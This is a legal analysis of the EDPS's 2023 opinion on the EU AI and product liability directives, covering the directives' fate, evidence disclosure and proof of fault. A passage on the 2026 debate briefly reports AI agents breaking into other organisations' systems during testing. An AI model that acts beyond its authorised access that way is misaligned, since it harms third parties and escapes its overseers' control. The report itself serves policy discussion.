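# EDPS Opinion 42/2023 on the AI Liability and Product Liability Directives

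## The opinion, the two proposals and what became of them

The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Opinion 42/2023 on the Proposals for two Directives on AI liability rules* is a short piece of legal advice on how people harmed by artificial intelligence should be compensated in the European Union. It appeared on 11 October 2023 and concerned two draft laws that the European Commission, the EU's executive, presented together on 28 September 2022. One draft revised the EU's rules on defective products. The other dealt with cases in which the victim of an AI system must show that a person or company was at fault. The product draft became law in 2024, and its rules apply from 9 December 2026. Most of the opinion's recommendations concerned the fault draft, which the Commission withdrew in 2025.

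### The EDPS and its power to advise

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is an independent authority with two jobs under Regulation 2018/1725, the data protection law for the EU's own administration. It checks that the EU's institutions, bodies, offices and agencies (the "EU institutions", including the Commission and Europol) respect people's rights when they handle personal data, and it advises them on all matters about such data. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, whose five-year term as Supervisor began in December 2019, signed the opinion.

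Article 42(1) of the regulation requires the Commission to consult the EDPS after adopting a proposal that affects the protection of personal data. The EDPS issued this opinion under Article 57(1)(g), which lets it give advice on request or on its own initiative. An own-initiative opinion cannot amend or delay a draft, and the Parliament and the Council (the national governments) need not answer it, so its influence depends on whether the negotiators find it persuasive.

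The EDPS's advisory remit is also limited to measures that relate to people's rights over their personal data, so the opinion covers only provisions "relevant from a data protection perspective". Wiewiórowski interpreted this remit broadly, since most of the recommendations concern evidence and proof in civil courts and would apply even where an AI system had not processed anyone's personal data. In 2021 the EDPS and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national data protection authorities, had urged legislators to write the rights and remedies of people subject to AI systems into the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Two years later the EDPS wanted to know whether the liability drafts would give those people a remedy in practice.

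### Fault, defect and the two drafts

Suppose a gardening company's robot mower, which steers by an AI vision system, runs over a neighbour's foot. Under fault-based liability, the neighbour must prove that someone breached a duty of care (the company ignored a warning, say, or the manufacturer skimped on testing) and that this breach caused the injury. Under no-fault liability, according to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*, the neighbour must prove only that the mower was defective, that there was damage, and that the defect caused it. A careful manufacturer can therefore still owe compensation. No-fault claims are easier to prove, but they can be brought only against manufacturers and certain other businesses in the supply chain, and only for certain kinds of damage.

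The Commission's proposal for a revised Product Liability Directive (the PLD proposal) is COM(2022) 495, and its proposal for an AI Liability Directive (the AILD proposal) is COM(2022) 496. The opinion's first two footnotes swap these numbers, so a reader who uses them to look up one proposal may find the other.

The PLD proposal was the no-fault half of the package. It was meant to replace a 1985 directive that was not written with software in mind. Under the European Commission's *Proposal for a directive on liability for defective products* (2022), AI systems count as products, and manufacturers are liable for changes they make after sale, including those made through software updates or machine learning. The draft also aimed to ensure that there was always a business in the EU that a victim could hold liable, and it eased the burden of proof in complex cases. Victims could claim for material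 losses from death, injury, damaged property, and lost or corrupted data.

The AILD proposal would have kept national fault law, so each member state would still have decided what counts as negligence and which losses deserve compensation. The proposal would have changed how claimants could prove their case. A court could have ordered disclosure of evidence about a high-risk AI system, meaning one in a category to which the AI Act attaches strict duties such as documentation and logging. Under certain conditions, the court would also have presumed that the fault of the provider or user had caused the system's output, unless the defendant disproved it (a rebuttable presumption). The provider is whoever develops the system, and the user is whoever operates it under their own authority. The final AI Act calls the user a "deployer".

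The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) does not reverse the burden of proof, because the Commission thought that requiring defendants to clear themselves might expose companies to higher liability and "hamper innovation". It chose what it considered the least intrusive tool instead, and planned to review later whether some AI operators should face no-fault liability, possibly with compulsory insurance. Its motives were partly commercial. In a 2020 survey, 43% of companies that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so named liability as an external obstacle, and the Commission estimated that common rules would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion in market value.

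The neighbour with the injured foot could have used either route, but only the AILD proposal could have helped someone whom an AI system wrongly refused a loan. The final product rules, in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) (the 2024 Directive), do not impose liability for pure economic loss, discrimination or an invasion of privacy alone. A data protection authority would presumably care most about this sort of harm.

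The stated aim of both drafts was to give victims of AI systems the same level of protection as victims in cases without AI. The Commission reasoned that complexity, autonomy and opacity can make it very hard, or too expensive, to identify the liable person and prove a claim. The EDPS agreed fully. The recommendations can be judged against this aim of equal protection. A measure that removes a handicap created by AI falls within it, but one that would put AI victims ahead of everyone else needs a further argument.

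The EDPS supported the proposals and accepted the Commission's description of safety and liability as two sides of the same coin. But it warned that new liability rules should not become a reason to relax the safeguards that reduce risk, and especially should not replace outright bans on practices such as social scoring, remote biometric identification in public places and inferring people's emotions. This concern applies whatever the two drafts say. Compensation comes after the harm, and only to people who notice it, sue and win, and much of what is wrong with mass biometric surveillance would never appear in anyone's claim for damages.

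### The seven recommendations

The EDPS closed with seven requests to the legislators:

1. Give people harmed by AI systems that EU institutions produce or use the same protection as other victims.
2. State expressly that the AILD proposal leaves EU data protection law untouched.
3. Apply the AILD proposal's disclosure of evidence and presumption of causation to all AI systems, high-risk or not.
4. Require whoever discloses evidence to add explanations that ordinary people can understand.
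5. Delete the last two sentences of recital 15, a non-binding passage that left out harm where a human acts on an AI system's advice.
6. Consider further ways to ease the victim's burden of proof.
7. Shorten the five-year wait before the review of the AILD proposal.

Five of these name the AILD proposal, and the request about the burden of proof came from the EDPS's comments on it. None concerns the PLD proposal alone. Timing alone would have made it hard for the opinion to influence the product rules, because by 11 October 2023 the Council had held its position for four months and the Parliament's committees had adopted theirs two days earlier.

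### How the product rules became law

Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on the product rules on 14 December 2023, nine weeks after the opinion. The Parliament voted for the text in March 2024 and the Council on 10 October. Their presidents signed it on 23 October 2024, which is the official date of the 2024 Directive. The agreed text was somewhat more favourable to victims than the draft. It added compensation for non-material losses such as pain and suffering, to the extent that national law compensates them, and gave people whose injuries are slow to appear up to 25 years to sue.

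The 2024 Directive's preamble cites the opinion of the European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, unions and civil society groups, but not that of the EDPS. The omission is only weak evidence that legislators neglected the EDPS's opinion, because the EU treaties require them to consult the committee on internal market laws of this kind, whereas the EDPS had volunteered its advice. Still, it fits with how little the EDPS asked to change in the product liability proposal.

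The 2024 Directive's starting date had to be corrected. As first printed in the Official Journal, the Directive applied to products placed on the market or put into service "after 9 December 2026", while the 1985 directive stayed in force only for products from before that date. Neither covered a product launched on 9 December itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), published on 7 May, changed the wording to "after 8 December 2026", so the new rules cover products from 9 December onwards. AI systems on the market before then stay under the 1985 directive. Someone injured by one of them in 2030 may therefore have to sue under the old law, unless the system has since undergone a substantial modification, which the 2024 Directive treats as essentially creating a new product.

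A directive also needs national legislation to carry it out, which is due by the same date, 9 December 2026. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that only Hungary had finished by 24 June 2026. Thirteen countries, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, were at some stage of preparation or drafting, and the other thirteen, including France, Spain and Poland, had taken no significant public step. A claimant cannot normally rely directly on an untransposed directive against a private company, so until the national parliament acts, the victim depends on how far judges can interpret existing national law to match the directive.

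The drafts also differed, although the 2024 Directive forbids member states to be stricter or more lenient except where it allows this. Finland and Sweden, for example, had dropped the word "excessive" from the description of the difficulties a claimant must show before a court may presume a defect. Faegre Drinker expected such differences to encourage claimants to seek out the most favourable court.

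### The end of the AILD proposal

Work on the AILD proposal had meanwhile been on hold pending the AI Act, whose definitions it borrowed. In July 2024, after the AI Act was adopted, the Commission sent the Parliament and the Council an updated text that followed the Act's final wording. According to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, the update also placed more responsibility on companies that deploy AI. That September, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee proposed extending the rules to general-purpose AI and other software. It also proposed replacing the directive with a regulation, which would apply directly in every member state without national legislation.

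On 11 February 2025 the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in its annual work programme, citing "no foreseeable agreement". Axel Voss, the German centre-right MEP in charge of the file, still planned a draft report for June and a plenary vote in early 2026. But on 20 May the Parliament's internal market committee adopted an opinion that called such a directive premature and unnecessary, by 32 votes to 15 according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*, and asked the legal affairs committee to propose rejection. The Commission formally decided to withdraw the proposal on 16 July 2025, and its *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025) appeared in the Official Journal on 6 October. The legal affairs committee voted down the one remaining option, a lawsuit against the Commission, on 3 December 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's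 *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

Those who wanted the AI Liability Directive withdrawn had several reasons. National governments had never shown much interest in it, and many asked what it would add once the revised Product Liability Directive covered software. Withdrawing it also suited the Commission's campaign to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. The Commission announced the withdrawal just after a summit in Paris at which US Vice President JD Vance had attacked European regulation of AI. In *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Cristina Frattone allowed that American pressure may have played a part but noted that the proposal's prospects had been poor before the summit.

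IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, also justified the withdrawal by saying that the directive would have led to fragmented rules across the member states. This is an odd argument for having no directive at all, because in 2022 the Commission had defended the same proposal on the ground that without it companies and victims would face 27 different liability regimes. Common rules on proof would have left large differences between national fault laws, but the withdrawal leaves all of those differences and gives up the common minimum that the directive would have set. The remedy for fragmentation would have been the regulation that the Parliament's study had recommended.

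Voss made much the same case for carrying on. He thought the 27 liability laws could perhaps be combined, but Stieffatre reported in *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* that he would consider dropping the text if it brought no added value. Civil society organisations protested in an open letter to the Commission. Frattone argued that the withdrawal hurts victims more than businesses. Companies would have needed national lawyers even under the draft, because it did not change the substance of fault law, whereas victims lost help with proof in the cases that the product rules do not cover. She also criticised the draft for its vague key thresholds and for leaving fault undefined.

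### The debate on bringing AI liability back

The question returned in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into other organisations' computers during testing. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the Commission was looking into incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) notes that Virkkunen repeatedly said at a summit in Dublin in mid-October that the AI Act was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. Several members of the Parliament, including Voss, disagreed.

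On 22 October the Parliament debated the global governance of AI in Strasbourg, and much of the debate was about the withdrawn directive. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the text back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted AI companies to answer for harm as other manufacturers do: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." She asked for a liability act that also covers the development and testing of AI, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook, and that those "screaming for more regulation" were living on another planet while European developers fell behind.

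*European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports a different answer from Jozef Síkela, who spoke for the Commission. He said the Commission had supported the directive, but the Council had been very reluctant and no agreement was in sight. He added that the AI Act and the revised product rules already covered certain aspects of liability.

Kokalari's argument is the weaker of the two. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, had pointed out in an interview shortly before the debate that the Act's fines punish a company without compensating anyone. The EDPS had feared in 2023 that liability rules might be used to excuse weaker safety rules, but three years later opponents of liability rules were citing the safety rules as the reason to do without them. Síkela's point is harder to answer, because no directive can pass without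 the governments, and neither Agius Saliba nor van Sparrentak explained why the governments would now agree to what they had ignored for two years.

The testing incidents expose a gap that was easy to overlook in 2022. Under the 2024 Directive, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, and the developer of an unreleased model could try that defence. Only natural persons can claim under the Directive, so a company like Hugging Face could not use it anyway. The AILD proposal would have let companies claim, but they would still have had to prove fault, and its disclosure rule covered only high-risk systems. An experimental agent is not necessarily high-risk. Reviving the proposal, as Agius Saliba asked, would therefore help the victims of such a test less than the new act that van Sparrentak had in mind.

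## Access to evidence about AI systems

Someone who sues over an AI system often has to prove facts that only the other side has recorded, such as how the developer tested the system or what data went into it. The AI Act requires record-keeping but does not entitle an injured person to see the records, as the Commission acknowledged in the AILD proposal. Article 3 of the proposal was meant to provide that access.

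### How a disclosure order would have worked

If a bank's AI system wrongly refused someone a loan, Article 3 would have applied, because the AI Act lists credit scoring as high-risk. The applicant would first have had to ask the bank (the user) or the company that built the system (the provider) for the relevant evidence. If they refused, she could have asked a court to order disclosure before suing anyone. The Commission wanted people to find out at this stage whether they had a claim and against whom, because many firms may be involved in one system. It also expected some weak claims to end there. Someone who had already sued could have asked the court for disclosure without a prior refusal.

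The applicant would also have needed enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The proposal did not define plausibility, but it must have meant less than proof, or Article 3 would have been pointless. The bank's letter of refusal alone would probably not have been enough, but records of a steady income and no missed payments might have been. A strict judge could still have demanded the evidence that the applicant was trying to obtain.

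A court could have made a disclosure order only against providers, users, and businesses that take on a provider's duties under the AI Act, for instance by selling someone else's system under their own name. During a lawsuit, the court could have ordered a company outside the suit to disclose evidence only after the claimant had made "all proportionate attempts" to get it from the defendant. Any order could have covered only evidence the company had "at its disposal" about a specific system suspected of causing the damage.

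The court also had to limit the order to what was necessary and proportionate. The Commission gave the example of an order covering only the parts of the records or data sets that the claimant needs to prove a breach of the AI Act. Trade secrets would not have blocked disclosure, but the court had to take them into account and could limit who saw the documents or attended the hearings.

If a defendant disobeyed an order to disclose evidence, the court would have presumed the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. For example, if the applicant sued the provider and it withheld the records of how it had checked its training data, the court would have presumed that the data fell short of the AI Act's quality criteria, unless the provider proved otherwise. The applicant would still have had to connect this breach to the refusal of her loan, and the proposal had a separate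 presumption for that connection.

This sanction applied only to defendants in a pending claim. A company that refused the applicant's first request risked only a court order, and one that disobeyed an order made before any lawsuit faced only the penalties of national law. The draft also allowed only someone who had already sued to ask the court to have evidence preserved, a weakness the EDPS did not mention. The final AI Act requires a system's automatic logs to be kept for at least six months, so a company might lawfully have deleted them while the applicant was still trying to find out whether she had a case.

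### Should the rules have covered lower-risk systems?

The EDPS objected that Article 3 covered only high-risk systems. Other systems can be just as opaque, so their victims can find it just as hard to get evidence, and the harm to an individual can be serious even if the risk to society is small. The opinion gave the example of AI that decides eligibility for home or liability insurance. The example still applies under the final AI Act, which lists the assessment and pricing of life and health insurance as high-risk but not home or liability insurance. A person wrongly refused home insurance may lose a mortgage over it, yet Article 3 would not have helped her get evidence. A loan applicant, by contrast, could have asked for the bank's records.

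The Commission explained in recital 18 that it set the limit because the AI Act requires detailed documentation only for high-risk systems, and it did not want operators of lower-risk systems to have to document them to a similar level. But extending Article 3 to lower-risk systems would not have imposed that burden, because the article did not require anyone to create records. If it had covered the home insurer, the insurer would have had to hand over any relevant material it already held, but could not have been penalised for failing to produce logs it had never kept.

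Elsewhere in the proposal, the Commission wrote that parties without duties under the AI Act "therefore have no access to the evidence". This does not follow, because an insurer that buys or builds a system to screen customers will normally have a contract, test results and a record of past decisions, whether or not a regulator requires them.

A better defence of the limit is that disclosure works well only where another law makes companies keep records. If a court can order disclosure only of existing records, a careful operator with full files is more exposed than a careless one with none. For high-risk systems, the AI Act counters the resulting incentive to avoid keeping records, but nothing in the proposal would have done so for other systems. Extending Article 3 might therefore have helped victims less than the EDPS hoped, and might even have led some companies to record less. Even so,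 that hardly justifies denying the home insurance applicant the files that do exist.

The Commission's companion PLD proposal also weakens the case for limiting disclosure to high-risk AI systems. It let courts order the maker of any allegedly defective product to disclose evidence, regardless of the product's risk level. The Commission evidently did not think disclosure too heavy a burden for makers of household appliances, or of lower-risk AI systems that injure someone.

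The EDPS had a better argument than the Commission, but it may have asked for slightly too much, since some AI systems are simple enough that the people they harm have no special difficulty proving a claim. A test based on how hard the evidence is to get would have served the aim of equal protection better than either the Commission's limit or a rule for all AI. The AILD proposal already used a similar test for causation in lower-risk cases.

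### Evidence that only experts can read

The EDPS's second objection was that applicants might not understand the evidence they obtained. In practice, they would have received the technical documentation and logs that the AI Act requires, which the EDPS feared might be "only understandable by a handful of experts". It recommended that clear explanations accompany them, citing as a model the draft AI Act's rule that providers must supply instructions for use that are clear and comprehensible to users.

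That model is less demanding than the recommendation. The "users" in that rule are mostly businesses such as the bank, whose customers may not understand instructions that its risk department can follow. The EDPS wanted explanations in a "generally understandable form", which would have required a new kind of document written for the victim.

Difficulty understanding technical evidence may not be unique to AI. Patients who sue a hospital usually cannot read their own scans, so they hire an expert. A loan applicant could do the same, and in a contested case would probably have to, because the explanation would come from the opposing party and a sensible lawyer would not rely on it alone. The case for explanations is strongest before the lawsuit, when the applicant is deciding whether an expert is worth paying for. A short, honest account of what the system does and which data it used could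 settle that question at little cost.

The recommendation is also hard to reconcile with the first one. The best answer to the Commission's worry about burdens was that Article 3 required companies only to hand over what they already had. A duty to write explanations would have required them to produce something new, which could be substantial work for a small operator of a lower-risk system. The two requests are compatible only if the court can weigh the effort of writing an explanation against its usefulness in the case, and the EDPS did not spell out that safeguard.

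Neither request visibly affected the AILD proposal. In the Commission's updated text of July 2024, Article 3 replaces "user" with "deployer" and adds cross-references to the final AI Act, but it still covers only high-risk systems and contains no duty to explain. The reasoning in Recital 18 is also unchanged.

### Article 9 of the 2024 Directive

With the AILD proposal gone, the EU's general rule on evidence about harmful AI is Article 9 of the 2024 Directive. It is broader than Article 3 in some ways and narrower in others:

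| | AILD proposal, Article 3 | 2024 Directive, Article 9 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | High-risk AI systems | All products, including software |
| Who can ask | Claimants and people considering a claim | Claimants; defendants can also ask claimants for evidence |
| Before a lawsuit | Yes, after a refused request | Left to national law |
| Evidence held by others | From providers and users outside the lawsuit, as a last resort | Left to national law |
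| Form of the evidence | No rule | The court can require it to be easy to understand |
| If the defendant disobeys | The court presumes a breach of duty | The court presumes that the product is defective |

The Product Liability Directive gives product claims the scope of disclosure that the EDPS wanted for fault claims. This does not help the home insurance applicant, because the Directive does not cover her kind of loss.

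The rule on the form of evidence comes close to the EDPS's other request. A court can require a party to present evidence in an "easily accessible and easily understandable manner" if the cost and effort are proportionate, a safeguard missing from the opinion. But it is not clear how far this power goes. Under the preamble, disclosure can include new documents that the defendant creates "by compiling or classifying the available evidence", such as a list of log entries sorted by date. Explaining why a neural network mistook a foot for grass goes beyond compiling or classifying, so a manufacturer could argue that Article 9 does not require it.

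The matters left to national law could be just as important. In the example of the neighbour whose foot the robot mower ran over, Article 9 helps only once the neighbour has sued. In a country without pre-trial disclosure, the neighbour must therefore take on the cost of a lawsuit before seeing any of the manufacturer's records. The gardening company that was using the mower may hold the most useful records, such as the mower's settings and maintenance history. But the company is not liable under the Directive merely for using the mower, so it would normally be a third party to the claim, and whether a court can order it to disclose anything depends on national law. Article 3 would have dealt with both problems if the mower counted as high-risk.

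### Did the opinion influence Article 9?

The "easily understandable" rule resembles the EDPS's fourth recommendation but did not come from it, because the Council of the EU and the Parliament's committees had both settled their positions before the opinion appeared. The Council's text had no such rule. The wording appears, almost exactly as in the final law, in the European Parliament's *Report on the proposal for a directive on liability for defective products*, which two committees approved by 33 votes to 2 on 9 October 2023, according to Agence Europe's *Product liability, MEPs adopt their position*. A Council table comparing the negotiating texts dates the Parliament's report 18 October, a week after the opinion, which could mislead anyone tracing the wording.

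The idea appeared even earlier in an amendment listed in Parltrack's *Activities of René REPASI related to 2022/0302(COD)*, a page from a database of the Parliament's work. Under that amendment, companies would deliver evidence "in the most accessible manner possible", in both form and content. Parltrack's *Activities of Eugen JURZYCA related to 2022/0302(COD)* dates other amendments from the same round to 4 May 2023.

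At most, the opinion gave the Parliament's negotiators one more argument for keeping their wording in the talks that followed. If it did, the argument helped them little, since the committees had wanted a firm duty to present evidence understandably and "without undue delay", and the final law only gives courts the power to require it. The Council and the Parliament's committees had also each written texts that left pre-trial disclosure to national law before the opinion was issued.

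### Explanations under data protection law

The loan applicant has another way to get an explanation without relying on either directive. Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to certain automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check found her not creditworthy enough.

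The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into the result. Neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. Telling her how far different data about her would have changed the result could be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever trade secrets are at stake.

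The judgment supports the EDPS's view that technical material alone does not inform the person affected. It also covers cases that Article 3 would not have covered. If the decision was automated, the home insurance applicant can use this right even though the system is not high-risk, and she does not have to show a plausible claim or go to court first. The opinion's discussion of explanations does not mention the right, although the GDPR already contained it.

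However, it is limited as a source of evidence. It covers only decisions about a person that are based on automated processing of personal data and significantly affect that person, so the neighbour with the injured foot cannot use it. Even the loan applicant would learn only how the system treated her own data. She would not learn how the developer tested the system or whether the bank ignored warnings, and a claim based on fault usually depends on those facts.

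### The delay of the high-risk duties

All these disclosure rules depend on what records companies have kept, and in 2026 the EU postponed the most extensive record-keeping duties. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including technical documentation and automatic logging, were due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as credit and recruitment, and from August 2028 to AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules.

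The new product liability rules start before the AI Act's record-keeping duties for high-risk AI systems, so for a year or more courts will be able to order disclosure about systems whose makers did not yet have to keep those records. Many makers will have test reports and some logs anyway, for commercial reasons or under other laws, but the victim will depend on what each company chose to keep. The delay also weakens a useful sanction. Under the 2024 Directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it lacks the means of logging that the law requires, but a claimant cannot use this presumption against a system that the law does not yet require to log anything.

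Some high-risk systems may never have to meet the documentation and logging requirements that Article 3 of the proposed AI Liability Directive relied on. The AI Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when its duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly, and sets a separate deadline for those meant for public authorities. A credit-scoring system launched in the spring of 2027 could therefore still be in use years later without those records.

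## Proving fault and causation

A claimant who obtains records about an AI system must still prove a case with them. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to sort emergency patients by urgency. A woman arrives with a heart attack but without the usual chest pain. The system ranks her as low priority, and a clinician approves the ranking. She waits for hours and suffers lasting heart damage. She later suspects that the developer trained the system mostly on men's records, and that the hospital never taught its staff when to overrule it.

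### What Article 4 would have presumed

Under ordinary fault rules, the patient has to prove that the developer or the hospital breached a duty of care, that the breach led the system to rank her too low, and that the low ranking caused her injury. AI makes the link between the breach and the ranking especially hard to prove. Even if she shows that the training data contained too few women, the developer can reply that a system trained on balanced data might have made the same mistake. *The European AI Liability Directives* (Hacker, 2023) gives the example of a bank customer whom face recognition software mistakes for a robber. Even the best systems misidentify some people, so proving that the training data was bad does not prove that it caused this particular error.

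Article 4 of the AILD proposal dealt with that link alone. A court would have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the system's output, or its failure to produce one, if the case met three conditions:

1. The claimant had proved the fault, or the court had presumed it because the defendant disobeyed a disclosure order. The fault had to breach a duty directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred.
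2. It was reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the fault had influenced the output.
3. The claimant had proved that the output gave rise to the damage.

A developer's failure to file documents with an authority would not have counted in an injury claim, because filing documents does not protect people from physical injury. Training a triage system on data from too few women probably would have counted, and it could well have affected how the system ranked a female patient. The developer could then have rebutted the presumption of causation by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage.

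The patient would still have needed a cardiologist to testify that earlier treatment would have prevented the damage to her heart. Someone would need the same testimony if a nurse had wrongly told them to wait, so this requirement was consistent with the aim of equal protection. Leaving the patient to prove fault was more controversial.

### Claims against the developer and the hospital

The final AI Act lists emergency patient triage as high-risk, so special rules would have applied. Under Article 4(2), only certain breaches of the AI Act counted as fault by the provider of a high-risk system: poor training or testing data, too little transparency, a design that prevents effective human oversight, inadequate accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity, and failure to correct or withdraw a faulty system immediately. The patient's complaint about the data fits this list. If she proved the breach,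 the developer would have had to pay for experts to show that the data made no difference. But she would first have had to pay her own experts to prove it, and Hacker points out that she could not know whether the data were worth analysing until someone had analysed them.

Under Article 4(4), she would also have lost the presumption if the defendant showed that she could reasonably access enough evidence and expertise to prove the link herself. The Commission hoped this exception would encourage companies to keep good records and disclose them. It also meant the defendant could use the records she had obtained through the court against her, even though complete logs may not explain why a neural network ranked her low. Hacker asked whether "reasonably accessible" expertise includes an expensive expert witness, and argued from the recitals that it should not.

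The patient could have relied on the failure of the hospital, as the system's user, to follow the instructions for using or monitoring the system. Hacker found this rule flawed because the presumption connected the fault to the system's output, but a clinician reviews a ranking only after the system has produced it. The hospital could therefore have argued that the ranking would have been the same however carefully the clinician reviewed it. The patient needed a presumption that the careless review caused her injury, which Article 4 did not contain.

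This criticism is right about the sign-off but goes too far if it extends to monitoring over time. If the hospital had noticed a run of earlier mistakes and suspended the system, the system would never have ranked her. Hacker considered it far-fetched that earlier oversight would have led someone to redesign the system, but suspending it is much easier. The user's possible faults in the 2022 proposal already included failing to monitor a system as instructed or to suspend it where appropriate, and the Commission's updated text of July 2024 put monitoring and suspension in a separate point. That text did not change what the court would presume, so a careless sign-off remained a problem.

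### The test for lower-risk systems

If the triage system had not been high-risk, Article 4(5) would have allowed the presumption only where the court considered it "excessively difficult" for the patient to prove the causal link. The EDPS objected that this "wrongly suggests that such situations will remain exceptional".

The proposal's recitals were more favourable to claimants than this criticism implies. They said that a system's opacity and autonomy could make proof excessively difficult, and that the claimant did not have to explain the system or how it made proof harder. A court could easily have found that a neural network met the test. But recitals do not bind courts, and claimants could have faced a dispute over whether the difficulty was "excessive", which victims of high-risk systems would have avoided. The EDPS was right that the test was an extra hurdle, but it is less clear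 that it would have defeated many claims.

The EDPS wanted the presumption to apply to all AI systems regardless of risk. This would not necessarily have helped every claimant, because the high-risk rules contained restrictions. A claimant could have relied on any protective duty in EU or national law against the provider of a lower-risk system, but only on a specific list of breaches against the provider of a high-risk one. Hacker noted that this list omitted the duty to draw up technical documentation. Applying the list to all systems would have limited the claims of people harmed by lower-risk systems to breaches of requirements that the AI Act does not impose on those systems. However, these claimants would have benefited from Article 4(4), under which the defendant has to show that proof is accessible.

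The EDPS did not say which of these rules it would keep. The best combination would have let all claimants rely on any protective duty and all defendants use the exception for accessible evidence. Victims of simple, well-documented software would then have had no special advantage. The triage patient could have relied on duties outside the list, such as a national duty to investigate complaints from other hospitals.

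### When a clinician signs off

The clinician's signature might have kept the patient's claim out of the directive. Recital 15 excluded damage caused by a human assessment where the AI system "only provided information or advice" that the person took into account. The Commission reasoned that such damage can be traced to a human act, so causation is no harder to prove than in a case without AI. If a court had applied this exclusion, the patient would have lost both the presumption and the right to disclosure.

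The EDPS feared that companies would exploit this exclusion by adding a person who merely "rubber-stamps" the system's results. It mentioned automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. It also noted that the exclusion appeared only in a recital, with no matching article, and recommended deleting both sentences.

The Commission's reasoning works if the clinician examined the patient and formed an independent view, since the patient can then sue over a bad medical judgment in the usual way. It does not work if the clinician reasonably trusted the system, because following a well-tested tool may not be negligent. The patient would then have no claim over the clinician's conduct and no help in proving the developer's fault, even if nobody had tried to evade the law. Hacker also objected that standards for proper oversight are lacking, so it may be just as hard to prove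 that poor oversight caused the damage, and that the recital, if taken literally, would have made Article 4's reference to users' oversight duties largely pointless.

Deleting the two sentences would have only partly helped the patient. She would still have had to prove that the ranking caused her injury, and the developer could have blamed the clinician's decision. An article stating that human approval does not by itself break the causal link would have protected her better.

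The EU Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem on 7 December 2023, eight weeks after the opinion, in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates scores for lenders. The GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect people. The Court had to decide whether calculating a score could be such a decision when a lender has the final say. It held that it could, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The Court reasoned that treating the score as mere preparation for the lender's decision would leave a gap in protection and make the rules easy to circumvent.

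Although the judgment concerns data protection and does not determine who caused an injury, its test is better than the one in recital 15 because it depends on how much weight the output carried, not merely on whether a human took part. The hospital's clinicians draw strongly on the system if they confirm nearly every ranking within seconds, but not if they examine patients themselves and often change the order. The Commission's updated text appeared seven months after the judgment but kept both sentences of recital 15 unchanged.

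With the EDPS's changes, the patient would have had a better chance of using the directive and would have received an explanation of the developer's records. Extending the presumption to lower-risk systems would not have helped her, because the presumption already covered triage. She would still have had to prove that the developer or the hospital was at fault.

### Who should have to prove fault?

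The EDPS considered this last requirement too hard on victims and asked legislators to consider further ways to ease it. It mainly discussed reversing the burden of proof, but did not choose an option. Under a full reversal, the patient would have to show only that she was injured and that the system was involved. The developer would then have to prove that its data were adequate or made no difference, and the hospital would have to prove that it had trained and supervised its staff properly. The biggest change would be that the patient would win, instead of lose, when the evidence is missing or inconclusive.

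In a resolution of 20 October 2020, the European Parliament asked that operators of AI systems be liable unless they proved that the harm occurred without their fault, and that some high-risk systems be subject to strict (no-fault) liability. Consumer groups wanted the burden of proof reversed for all AI products. According to the EDPS, they told the Commission that consumers find it almost impossible to prove fault and even harder to prove causation, because companies hold the information. They argued that a consumer should have to prove only the damage. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) describes a similar difficulty in product cases, where a victim may be unable to prove that an alternative design would have avoided the harm.

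Representatives of the technology and software industry called a general reversal of the burden of proof unjustified. In the Commission's public consultation, which drew 233 responses, most businesses also considered strict liability disproportionate, although smaller companies were more open to easing the burden of proof. The Commission decided against a reversal because it was worried about innovation.

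The aim of equal protection provides a better argument against a general reversal. If a nurse had made the same mistake without AI, the patient would normally have to prove negligence. A full reversal would put a patient harmed by AI in a better position than the nurse's patient, even where the AI system was simple and its records complete. The consumer groups' point about information justifies strong disclosure rules and a reversal where disclosure fails, but not necessarily a reversal in every case.

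The EDPS also expected AI systems to cause discrimination and arbitrary decisions even when companies had apparently met their duties under the AI Act. A company that has met its duties can prove that it was not at fault even if the burden of proof is reversed, so only strict liability would help those victims.

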